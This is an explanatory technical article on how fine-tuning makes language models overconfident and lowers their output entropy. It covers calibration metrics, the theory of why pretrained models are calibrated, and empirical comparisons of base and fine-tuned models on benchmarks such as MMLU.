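# Overconfidence and Loss of Entropy in Fine-Tuned Language Models

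## What do entropy, confidence and calibration mean for a language model?

Fine-tuning tends to produce two related changes in a large language model: overconfidence and loss of entropy. A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text. Developers first train it on a very large body of text (pretraining), then on smaller, chosen material so that it answers questions, follows instructions or solves problems (fine-tuning). Fine-tuning usually concentrates probability on fewer continuations. The model often becomes more accurate and fluent, but its probabilities can overstate how often it is right, and its answers to the same request can be very similar. Researchers measure these changes mostly with quantities from information theory and the study of forecasts.

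### From logits to text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes one number, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. These probabilities form the next-token distribution. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model given "So long and thanks for" assigns 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". To generate text, a program picks one token, appends it and runs the model again on the longer text.

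The decoding method is the rule for picking the token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, here "all". Beam search extends several partial continuations at once and keeps those with the highest total probability. Sampling picks a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so it would pick "that" about one time in twelve.

Temperature alters the odds before the draw. It is a number T that divides every logit u ahead of the softmax:

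p(i) = exp(uᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / T)

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to sum to 1, which raises "all" from 0.44 to 0.58 and lowers "that" from 0.08 to 0.02. A temperature of 2 takes square roots before rescaling, which moves the two tokens to 0.35 and 0.15. The ranking of the tokens stays the same, and as the temperature approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding.

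Nucleus sampling excludes unlikely tokens. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) defines the nucleus as the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen value p. With p at 0.9, the nucleus in the example is "all", "the" and "your", whose probabilities add up to 0.92. The method drops "that", rescales the probabilities of the other three tokens and samples from them. The nucleus is larger when many continuations are plausible than when one token dominates.

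Greedy decoding, beam search and low-temperature sampling all favor the most probable text. They are commonly called mode-seeking decoding because the mode of a distribution is its most probable value. The most probable long text is unlike ordinary human writing.

### Base models and what fine-tuning adds

A base model is a model that has been pretrained but not fine-tuned. It has learned to continue text of all kinds, and it treats a question as text to continue.

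*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows the difference between a base model and a fine-tuned one with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base answered George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the 2009 calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a fine-tuned model, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

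Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues training a language model on chosen example texts, typically prompts paired with good responses. Each update raises the probability of the example's next token, given the tokens before it.

Preference tuning uses pairs of whole responses to the same prompt, each labeled with the one a judge preferred. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to these preferences, then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the labeled pairs without a reward model.

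Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which *Tulu 3* (2024) named, replaces the reward model with an automatic check, such as comparing an answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer. The language model generates its own attempts, and training makes the successful ones more probable.

### Entropy, cross-entropy and perplexity

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. For a model that assigns probability q(x) to each token x, it is

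H(q) = −Σ q(x) ln q(x)

Entropy is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. It is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely, which for four tokens gives ln 4 = 1.39 nats. The distribution after "So long and thanks for" has an entropy of 1.21 nats, and a temperature of 0.5 reduces it to 0.94. Sharpening means lowering entropy by moving probability to the options that already rank highest. Sharpening is pure when the options keep their order, as they do under a change of temperature.

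Nothing in the formula for entropy refers to the world outside the model. Cross-entropy does: it is the average negative log-probability that the model gives to text written by others. If p(x) is the true frequency with which token x follows, then

H(p, q) = −Σ p(x) ln q(x)

Adding and subtracting Σ p(x) ln p(x) splits this into two parts:

H(p, q) = −Σ p(x) ln p(x) + Σ p(x) ln [p(x) / q(x)] = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

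H(p) is the entropy of the true distribution, and no model's cross-entropy can be lower. KL(p‖q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution to the model, which is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. So a model minimizes its cross-entropy only by matching the true distribution. Perplexity is the exponential of cross-entropy, so a perplexity of 4 corresponds to a uniform guess among four tokens.

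Suppose human writers follow a certain phrase with one token 70% of the time and another 30% of the time. Model A has learned exactly these odds. Model B assigns 99% probability to the first token.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 0.70 / 0.30 | 0.99 / 0.01 |
| Entropy (nats) | 0.61 | 0.06 |
| Cross-entropy (nats) | 0.61 | 1.39 |
| KL divergence (nats) | 0 | 0.78 |
| Perplexity | 1.84 | 4.01 |
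| Accuracy of the top token | 70% | 70% |

Both models rank the same token first, so greedy decoding gives the same output and the same accuracy. The difference between them doesn't matter to someone who only wants the most likely token. Almost all of Model B's cross-entropy comes from the 30% of cases in which writers chose the second token, where its loss is 4.61 nats per case. A model that hedged at 50/50 would have a cross-entropy of only 0.69 nats. Model B is equivalent to Model A at a temperature of about 0.18, so the two differ only by sharpening.

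The same comparison works for whole texts. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) compared the entropy of models' generations with their cross-entropy on human text, using models of up to about 70 billion parameters. The two should be equal if a model has the right amount of uncertainty. In base models, entropy per token rose above cross-entropy as generations grew longer, because small errors accumulated in the text the model was continuing. Lowering the temperature and instruction tuning (fine-tuning on instructions and responses) both reduced entropy and raised cross-entropy. The largest instruction-tuned models had too little entropy. Some reduction in entropy can therefore correct a fault of base models, although Cao and colleagues found that every practical way of achieving it made the models worse at covering what people write.

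### Calibration and how to measure it

The confidence of a prediction is the probability that the model attaches to the answer it picks. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches the frequency with which it is right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, put the condition formally:

P(correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1

If a model is calibrated, 80 of every 100 predictions it makes with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. In the example, Model A is calibrated, with a confidence of 0.70 and an accuracy of 70%, while Model B is overconfident by 29 percentage points. Calibration applies to a set of predictions, since a single answer is either right or wrong.

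To check calibration on real data, researchers sort predictions into bins by confidence and compute the accuracy within each bin. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence. A calibrated model lies on the diagonal, and an overconfident one lies below it. Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the share of predictions in each bin:

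ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here is a made-up set of 100 answers in three bins.

| Confidence | Answers | Mean confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/3 | 20 | 0.25 | 6 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | 30 | 0.55 | 15 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 2/3 to 1 | 50 | 0.95 | 35 | 0.70 | 0.25 |

The ECE is 0.20 × 0.05 + 0.30 × 0.05 + 0.50 × 0.25 = 0.15. The model is slightly underconfident at low confidence and badly overconfident at high confidence, where half of its answers lie, but the ECE does not show this difference. The ECE also depends on the choice of bins. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) reports an ECE of 0.050 for one confidence signal with fifteen bins and 0.034 with ten, on the same answers.

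The Brier score, which needs no bins, is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. Model A's expected score is 0.21 and Model B's is 0.29. Model B is right 70% of the time, but its score is worse than the 0.25 it would get with a constant confidence of 0.5. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the true probability.

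*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 leading models to state their confidence and graded the results with the Brier score. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several models with reasonable accuracy did worse than a baseline of calibrated random guessing.

### Where to read a model's confidence

In the two-token example, confidence is easy to read because the prediction is a single token. Multiple-choice questions are nearly as simple, since the probability of the letter A, B, C or D stands for the whole answer. Longer answers are harder, partly because the probability of a sequence is the product of its token probabilities, which shrinks with every added token. Researchers often correct for length, but the result still measures confidence in one wording, and the same meaning can be worded in many ways.

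*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of asking a model for the capital of France. The model may answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris", so its probability spreads over these phrasings even if it never names another city. To measure confidence in the meaning instead, the paper samples many answers at a temperature of 1 and uses another model to reduce each to a short canonical form. Semantic confidence is the share of sampled answers that have the same meaning as the most common one. If eight answers out of ten mean Paris, one means Rome and one means Berlin, it is 0.8. Token entropy can be high while semantic confidence is close to 1. Base models tend to be calibrated in this semantic sense too, apparently because training would otherwise have missed an easy way to reduce the loss.

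A user can also ask the model how sure it is. This takes only one short response and works with commercial models that do not reveal their token probabilities, but the answer depends heavily on how the question is asked. Ghosh and colleagues asked five small Qwen2.5 models, made by Alibaba, for their confidence in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, a choice among five verbal labels, and a decision to answer or pass. The rank correlations between the formats were 0.13, −0.07 and 0.25, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. In the third format, a correct answer earned one point and a wrong one lost two, so answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right exceeds two thirds. Yet the models passed in 27% of the cases where their stated confidence was 90 or more. The three formats do not seem to measure a single underlying quantity.

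Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a model's token probabilities may be well calibrated when its stated confidence is not, or the reverse. Users usually see only the text, including its hedges and refusals, so well-calibrated token probabilities don't directly help them. A claim that fine-tuning damages calibration is incomplete unless it specifies which of these signals it refers to.

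### Calibration is not discrimination

A confidence score can also be useful if it ranks right answers above wrong ones. This is called discrimination, and the usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains AUROC as how often a randomly drawn correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly drawn incorrect one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

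A model's confidence can be calibrated without discriminating between right and wrong answers. For example, a model that is right on 70% of questions and gives every answer a confidence of 0.7 has an ECE of zero but an AUROC of 0.5, so its scores can't help anyone decide which answers to check. Another model might be right half the time, with a confidence of 0.99 in every correct answer and 0.90 in every wrong one. Its AUROC is 1, since a threshold at 0.95 would catch every error, but its ECE is about 0.45. The second model's poor calibration is much easier to fix than the first model's lack of discrimination. Anyone with a set of marked answers can map the second model's scores onto realistic probabilities, but remapping can't separate the first model's right answers from its wrong ones because they all have the same score.

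The Brier score is sensitive to both properties, and a standard decomposition shows how:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the squared calibration gap, so lower is better. Resolution measures how far accuracy at each level of confidence departs from overall accuracy, so higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on overall accuracy. Ghosh and colleagues applied the decomposition to 842 questions with both a stated confidence and a measure of agreement among ten sampled answers. Stated confidence had the better ECE, 0.033 against 0.068 with ten bins, largely because its calibrated values stayed close to the overall success rate of 28%. Agreement had twice the resolution, 0.064 against 0.032, and the better Brier score, 0.147 against 0.171. Choosing between the two signals by ECE alone would have favored stated confidence, which is less useful for finding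 errors.

Training can also lower ECE without raising AUROC. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found this in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, where they trained Qwen3-8B with a reward for correct answers minus the squared error of its stated confidence. Before training, the model gave one of a few high confidence values for nearly every answer. Training only changed how often it used each value, until its average confidence matched its accuracy. On a harder mathematics benchmark, accuracy was 39.1% lower than on an easier one, but mean confidence was only 9.7% lower.

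### Repetition and mode collapse

Loss of variety also takes two forms, which writers on the subject do not always distinguish. The first is repetition within one text, where words, phrases or sentences recur. Holtzman and colleagues gave OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 the opening of a news story about unicorns in the Andes and decoded with beam search. The continuation repeatedly named the National Autonomous University of Mexico. A crude measure of this repetition is the type-token ratio (TTR), the number of unique tokens divided by the total number of tokens. For "the cat sat on the mat", counted in words, the TTR is 5/6.

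In mode collapse, repeated samples for one prompt come out nearly the same, although many good answers exist. Detecting it requires comparing outputs, because a model that gave every user the same well-made sonnet would still have a respectable type-token ratio each time. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) describes outputs that look unique to individual users but are repetitive as a collection. Its large sample of generated poems also contained a long tail of quite varied ones, so a collapsed model may still be capable of more variety than it usually produces.

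Collapse within an output and collapse across outputs need separate tests. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), the first test flags a sufficiently long text if at least half of its four-token sequences are repeats. The second flags texts from different inputs that are identical apart from capitals and spacing. Exact matching misses paraphrases, so other researchers compare meanings. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports similarity scores for 50 responses per prompt, sampled at a temperature of 2 with a filter against very unlikely tokens. Even with these settings, 81% of response pairs had a similarity above 0.7. The paper's term for what this report calls mode collapse is "intra-model repetition".

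Low entropy leads to mode collapse. If we draw ten independent samples from each model, all ten are the first token about 3% of the time for Model A and 90% of the time for Model B.

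## Why are pretrained models calibrated at all?

Base models tend to be calibrated even though pretraining only minimizes next-token cross-entropy, which has no explicit term for confidence. Part of the explanation is that cross-entropy, like the Brier score, is a proper scoring rule, so predicting the true probabilities gives the lowest expected loss. This doesn't fully explain calibration, because no real model learns the true probabilities of text.

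### Cross-entropy as a scoring rule

Suppose the answer to a certain kind of question is "yes" 60% of the time. A model's cross-entropy is lowest, at 0.673 nats, when it gives "yes" a probability of 0.6. It rises to 0.696 nats at 0.7 and 1.848 nats at 0.99. By contrast, training for accuracy alone could leave the model at 0.99, because every probability above 0.5 produces the answer "yes" and the same 60% accuracy.

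Training on cross-entropy doesn't always produce a calibrated model. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample with logistic regression, a simple method whose predicted probability follows an S-shaped curve. Half of the data points belong to class 0 and are spread evenly between −3 and 1. The other half belong to class 1 and are spread evenly between −1 and 3. The true probability of class 1 is therefore 0 below −1, 0.5 between −1 and 1, and 1 above 1. An S-curve can't match these steps, and the one with the lowest cross-entropy climbs gradually between −1 and 1, so it gives different probabilities to points that all have a true probability of 0.5. A constant prediction of 0.5 would be perfectly calibrated, but its cross-entropy is higher.

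### Calibration without a perfect model

Błasiok and colleagues also identified the property that logistic regression lacks: no relabeling of the predictor's outputs lowers its expected loss. A predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when it has this property. A relabeling changes the predictions without using the inputs again, for example by changing every 0.7 to 0.6. If 70% of the predictions made at 0.7 come true, no other number would give that group a lower loss. If only 60% come true, changing 0.7 to 0.6 lowers it. A predictor can be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

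Logistic regression fails because its curve has a fixed shape and can't carry out the relabeling. A deep neural network can carry out simple relabelings with a few extra layers, so ordinary training would plausibly learn them if they lowered the loss. This claim about training is a heuristic argument, not a proof.

For language models, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, reached a similar conclusion with a single derivative. Take the set A of all texts to which the model gives more than some threshold probability. Multiply their probabilities by a factor s and rescale the whole distribution to sum to 1. At s = 1, the slope of the cross-entropy is

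dL/ds = q(A) − p(A)

where q(A) is the share of the model's own output that falls in A and p(A) is the share of real text that does. Unless the two are equal, a small change in s lowers the loss, so training that has settled at a minimum should have made them nearly equal. This is a weaker property than a low ECE, because it concerns only one threshold. The general idea is older: *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) used a one-parameter correction to bring a model's entropy closer to that of real text and lower its loss at the same time.

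### From strings to meanings

Open-ended questions are harder to cover because a language model assigns probabilities to strings, not to meanings. Nakkiran and colleagues extended the argument to these questions by grouping answers that have the same meaning. Semantic confidence here is the total probability of the most likely group, and the prediction counts as correct if the reference answer belongs to that group.

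Their example is a model that is right on 60% of the questions where its semantic confidence is 0.7. For these questions, a simple correction multiplies the probability of every string in the largest class by a factor e^τ, then rescales the distribution to sum to 1. A factor of 0.643 lowers the class's probability from 0.7 to 0.6 without changing the relative odds of its different phrasings. The loss rises by 0.154 nats on the 60% of questions where the class was right and falls by 0.288 nats on the other 40%, an average decrease of 0.023 nats per question.

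A model is locally loss-optimal if no correction of this kind lowers its expected loss, where τ can be any function of the confidence with values between −1 and 1. Theorem 7 of the paper states that a model is perfectly confidence-calibrated over classes of meaning if and only if it is locally loss-optimal in this sense. The proof depends on the slope of the loss. Among questions with confidence c,

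dL/dτ = c − accuracy(c), at τ = 0

In the example, the slope is 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1, so a small negative τ lowers the loss. If confidence equals accuracy, the slope is zero, which is a minimum because the loss is convex in τ. Nakkiran and colleagues also proved an approximate version, in which a model is close to calibrated if and only if it is close to locally loss-optimal. However, small calibration errors add little loss, because the increase is roughly proportional to the square of the gap between confidence and accuracy. In the example, an error of one percentage point would add only about 0.0002 nats per question, so low loss can ensure only approximate calibration.

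The theorem holds for any model and any way of grouping answers, but it does not show that training produces a locally loss-optimal model. Nakkiran and colleagues need two more steps to show that, and they have proved only weaker versions of them. First, they assume that pretraining makes every improvement that is easy to learn. An earlier theorem supports this for an idealized procedure that finds the lowest loss among slightly larger networks, but developers do not train language models that way. Second, they conjecture that the correction is easy to learn if the model can predict the meaning of its own answer. They proved that a small circuit added to the model could compute the correction, but not that training would find it.

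### Predicting the answer before writing it

The second conjecture matters because a language model can only change the probability of an answer through its individual tokens. To make "Paris" answers less likely, it has to adjust its first token before the answer exists. Nakkiran and colleagues derived the necessary change:

new probability ∝ old probability × [1 + (e^τ − 1) g]

Here g is the probability that the finished answer will fall in the largest class if this token comes next. Suppose the answer to a question begins with "Paris", "Rome" or "It's", and e^τ is again 0.643. Since g is 1 after "Paris" and 0 after "Rome", their factors are 0.643 and 1. "It's" can introduce any city. If g is 0.7 after it, the factor is 0.75. Rescaling then lowers the probability of "Paris" by 14%, raises that of "Rome" by a third and leaves "It's" unchanged. If the model begins with "It's", the correction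 happens at the next token.

The correction therefore requires estimating where each possible beginning will lead. This should be easy for a question about a capital city and hard for a mathematics problem whose answer takes several steps to reach. Cao and colleagues faced a similar requirement in a different problem, correcting a model's entropy without raising its cross-entropy. They proved that a procedure could do this, but it has to predict the entropy of the text that would follow each candidate token, and they consider it impractical.

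Nakkiran and colleagues tested the look-ahead condition with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original model unchanged. They sampled 50 answers per question from a base model and reduced each to its short canonical form. Then they trained the added weights to produce these short answers directly from the question, skipping any reasoning steps the model would normally write. The target is the model's own distribution of answers, right or wrong, so the test needs no answer key. The score is the adapted model's cross-entropy on the sampled answers minus the entropy of those answers, which is the KL divergence between the two distributions. A score near zero means the distribution is easy to predict in advance.

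They ran this probe on grade-school mathematics problems with five Qwen2.5 base models, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, in three styles of response, which gives 15 cases. The cases with low scores were well calibrated. The cases with high scores and poor calibration were those with step-by-step reasoning, plus the smallest model when it answered in full sentences. This agrees with the theory, but all 15 cases come from one model family and one set of questions. Most of the contrast is between reasoning and answering directly, which also differ in other ways. The smallest model's poor calibration when answering in full sentences is useful extra evidence because it involves no reasoning.

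### What the experiments found

The main experiments comprise over 650 evaluations of models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Nakkiran and colleagues used four sets of questions:

- GSM8K, which contains grade-school word problems in mathematics
- OpenMathInstruct-2, mostly competition-level mathematics
- TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions
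- SimpleQA, factual questions selected to be difficult for earlier OpenAI models

Each prompt began with five examples in the desired style. The style was a short answer, a full sentence or, for mathematics only, chain-of-thought, where the model writes out its reasoning before the answer. For each question the researchers sampled 50 responses at a temperature of 1. They measured calibration over up to 10,000 questions per set with a smoothed version of ECE, which replaces the bins with a weighted average over nearby confidence values.

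Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, in a few words or in a sentence. On the competition problems, for example, the Qwen3 base models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters had calibration errors between 0.017 and 0.031 in these styles. Size made little difference, and even models with less than a billion parameters did well. More accurate base models were not better calibrated. Earlier studies of multiple-choice questions had found that calibration improved with scale, so confidence on those questions may behave differently from the confidence measured here.

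Fine-tuned models were often miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident. The theory allows this result but does not require it, since Theorem 7 relies on cross-entropy and does not cover other training objectives. Some of the errors are so large that they probably have other causes as well. In one response style, the fine-tuned Qwen3 models of the same three sizes had errors of about 0.95 on the competition problems. That is possible only if a model gives almost the same answer every time and is almost always wrong, which could be partly a problem with the answer format. An overconfident model's calibration error can't exceed its share of wrong answers, so a more accurate model has a lower maximum calibration error. Apart from this limit, accuracy and calibration error showed little relation among the overconfident models.

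A more controlled comparison used three models from one lineage: Mistral-7B, a version with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and a version with SFT followed by direct preference optimization (DPO). The DPO version was far worse calibrated than the other two. The theory would suggest this result, because pretraining and SFT both minimize cross-entropy and DPO does not. However, the comparison covers only one lineage, with one recipe for each stage. The first version of the paper attributed the miscalibration to instruction tuning by reinforcement learning, but in the conference version Nakkiran and colleagues attribute it to "instruction-tuning procedures" in general.

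Another weakness of the comparison between base and fine-tuned models is that the base models received questions as plain text, while the fine-tuned models received them in a chat format. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) points out that earlier work had tested instruction-tuned models only in the chat format, so the format might cause some of the calibration loss that other studies attribute to training.

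### Why reasoning makes base models underconfident

Chain-of-thought made base models miscalibrated on both sets of mathematics problems. For the three Qwen3 base models above, calibration error on competition problems rose to between 0.202 and 0.230. These models were calibrated on the same problems when they answered immediately, so mathematics itself is not the cause.

Reasoning makes the models more accurate, but they became underconfident because semantic accuracy depends only on which answer is most common, while semantic confidence is the share of attempts that give that answer. If a model solves a word problem correctly in 60 of 100 attempts and its mistakes scatter over many different numbers, the correct number is the most common answer. If every problem in the set is like this, semantic accuracy is 100% but semantic confidence is only 0.6. Nakkiran and colleagues found this pattern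 on the grade-school problems, where the most common answer was almost always right but often had only a small lead over the others.

Raising the confidence from 0.6 toward 1 would lower the loss, but to do so the model would have to assign more probability, from the first token, to the lines of reasoning that will end in the most common answer. It usually can't predict which ones those are until it has done the calculation. Chain-of-thought helps because it lets a model reach answers that it could not produce immediately, but this also removes the condition for calibration. The theory does not predict whether the model will be overconfident or underconfident. With chain-of-thought, fine-tuned models were underconfident on the grade-school problems and overconfident on the competition problems.

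In fine-tuned models, by contrast, reasoning can concentrate errors on fewer answers. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) switched reasoning on and off in two fine-tuned Qwen3 models without changing their weights. With reasoning on, two randomly chosen wrong answers to the same problem matched more often in all ten combinations of model and benchmark. For the 8-billion-parameter model on a set of 500 mathematics problems, the probability of a match rose from 0.379 to 0.509, and the number of distinct answers fell from 522 to 339. The direction of change was the same on problems that the model got wrong at least twice in both modes, so the higher accuracy of reasoning does not explain it. These figures do not measure calibration, and the answers were sampled at a temperature of 0.6 instead of 1. But they do show that reasoning does not always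 produce the scattered mistakes that make the base models underconfident.

### Where the theory stops applying

Kalai and colleagues proved that even a calibrated base model must make mistakes about arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that it can't infer from any pattern. The proportion of facts that appear exactly once in the training text estimates how many similar facts never appear. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of such facts wrong. Nakkiran and colleagues expect only the confidence in the top class to be calibrated, not the whole distribution of answers, because correcting the probability of every class would involve too many possible adjustments for a model to learn.

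The theory also concerns expected loss on the distribution used for evaluation. Base models train on more than trivia or word problems, so the argument assumes that pretraining covers such questions well enough for the model to behave as if it had trained only on them. It also assumes that the model can distinguish the kinds of question, because otherwise overconfidence on one kind could cancel underconfidence on another. These assumptions are reasonable for the four question sets in the experiments, but Nakkiran and colleagues would not expect the same result on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. A model that matches human writing will repeat a popular falsehood about as often as people do, and its confidence will reflect how common the belief is.

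Long texts are another difficulty. The experiments covered questions with one short answer to extract, but Cao and colleagues found that base models' entropy drifts away from their cross-entropy over long generations. Scale hardly narrows this gap, because at close to the rates they measured for newer models on ordinary prose, a tenfold reduction would take about ten billion times as much data.

Training with cross-entropy does not guarantee that a fine-tuned model will remain calibrated, mainly because the relevant loss is the loss on new examples. Pretraining often uses each text only about once, so loss on the training data is close to loss on new text, and developers usually stop before loss on new text rises. A model that has fitted a small training set almost perfectly can still have a much higher loss on new examples than it would with lower confidence. In *The Calibration Generalization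 Gap*, Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022) observed this in image classifiers trained repeatedly on the same 10,000 images. Calibration error on the training images fell toward zero, but on new images it rose close to the error rate. SFT can cause a related problem even without so much repetition, because its examples often differ from the questions that users or researchers later ask. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) offers this mismatch as an explanation for miscalibration after SFT.

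## How much calibration does fine-tuning cost, and at which stage?

Calibration usually gets worse during post-training, which is everything a developer does to a model after pretraining, typically SFT followed by preference tuning or reinforcement learning. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) found that large pretrained models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) included reliability diagrams for multiple-choice questions before and after post-training. The curve was close to the diagonal before post-training and clearly further from it afterwards.

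Few developers have published such a comparison since. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the reports for nine model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them. Current measurements come mostly from outside researchers, who work with open models because they need both the base model and the fine-tuned one.

### Six open models on multiple-choice questions

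In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of six models from Meta, Alibaba and Google. They used MMLU, a benchmark of four-option questions in 57 subjects, and measured confidence from the probabilities the models assigned to the letters A to D. To separate the effect of training from the effect of formatting, they tested each instruction-tuned model twice, once with the same plain text as the base model and once with the chat template, which marks the user's and assistant's parts of a conversation.

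| Model | Base: accuracy | Base: ECE | Tuned, plain text: ECE | Tuned, chat template: ECE | Tuned, chat template: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 | 69.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 | 79.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 | 73.0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 | 83.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 | 58.1% |
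| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 | 74.5% |
| Mean | 68.1% | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 | 72.9% |

Mean accuracy rose by about 5 percentage points and mean ECE by about 16. Training accounts for 13 of those 16 points and the chat template for the other 3.

The paper describes this ECE as covering the probabilities of all four options, but the numbers fit the chosen option alone better. Suppose Gemma 3 4B put all its probability on one letter and was right 58% of the time. The gap between confidence and accuracy would be 0.42 for the chosen letter and 0.14 for each of the others, so the average over all four would be 0.21, but the paper reports 0.421.

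If the figures do refer to the chosen answer, they also show how close each model came to the maximum ECE for an overconfident model, which is about equal to its share of wrong answers. Llama 3.1 70B was wrong 21% of the time and had an ECE of 0.109, about half its maximum. Gemma 3 4B was at its maximum, so it gave nearly full confidence to almost every answer, right or wrong. Both Llama models were at a little over half their maximums, the two Qwen3 models at 80% to 90%, and both Gemma models above 95%. The small and large models in each family were at similar percentages, so the developer's training recipe probably matters more here than size, although three families are too few to settle it.

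### Confidence in a model's own answers

The chat template has a larger effect when a model judges an answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed each instruction-tuned model a question with one candidate answer and asked how confident it was that the answer was correct. They placed the candidate either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had given it, or in the user's message. They tested all four options this way, so many of the answers in the assistant's turn were ones the model would not have chosen.

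They measured confidence as P(True), the probability of the word "true" when the model judges the answer; as a stated percentage; and as one of seven verbal labels from "very low" to "very high". On average, confidence in the same answer was 16, 18 and 27 percentage points higher, respectively, when it appeared in the assistant's turn. ECE was higher by 0.10, 0.18 and 0.26.

The paper calls this ownership bias. Sycophancy, the tendency of chat models to agree with the user, would have the opposite effect and favor answers in the user's message. The paper suggests that an answer's appearance in the assistant's turn acts as evidence for that answer, because a model normally gives the answer to which it assigns the highest probability.

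Their remedy, which needs no retraining, is to copy the model's answer into the user's message before asking for its confidence. The gain varied considerably. It was too small to be statistically significant for Llama 3.1 70B with percentages or verbal labels, and almost zero for Qwen3 4B with P(True). The same pattern appeared on grade-school mathematics, TruthfulQA and MMLU questions without answer options, and also in OpenAI's GPT-5.2, where moving the answer lowered ECE by 0.08 to 0.11. The comparison is imperfect because the percentage prompt used "your answer" in one case and "the answer" in the other.

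Moving the answer from the assistant's turn to the user's message reduces the overconfidence but does not remove it. Only one option per question is correct, so a model's confidence in the four options should add up to 100%. The move lowered the average total from about 198–315%, depending on the method, to about 135–243%.

Base models did better than instruction-tuned ones on these measures too. With P(True), mean ECE was 0.10 for base models and 0.29 for instruction-tuned models in the chat format. With stated percentages, it was 0.39 and 0.61. Three quarters of the candidate answers were wrong, so a model that gave every option 95% would have an ECE of 0.70, and these values are therefore not comparable with those in the table.

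### Other languages

The released models in these tests have been through several stages of training. In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues applied only SFT to three base models, using two public instruction datasets, OpenHermes and the Tülu 3 mixture. They tested the models on translated versions of MMLU: GlobalMMLU, with 42 languages and four options per question, and MMLU-ProX, with 29 languages and up to ten options. This table gives the average ECE.

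| Model | GlobalMMLU: base | OpenHermes | Tülu 3 | MMLU-ProX: base | OpenHermes | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.051 | 0.317 | 0.185 | 0.040 | 0.171 | 0.100 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.041 | 0.053 | 0.066 | 0.150 | 0.132 | 0.129 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.023 | 0.071 | 0.073 | 0.143 | 0.159 | 0.163 |

ECE rose in ten of the twelve comparisons. Both exceptions were for Mistral 7B on MMLU-ProX. On GlobalMMLU, the entropy of the answer distribution fell by 14% to 47%, while accuracy rose by only 1 to 5 percentage points.

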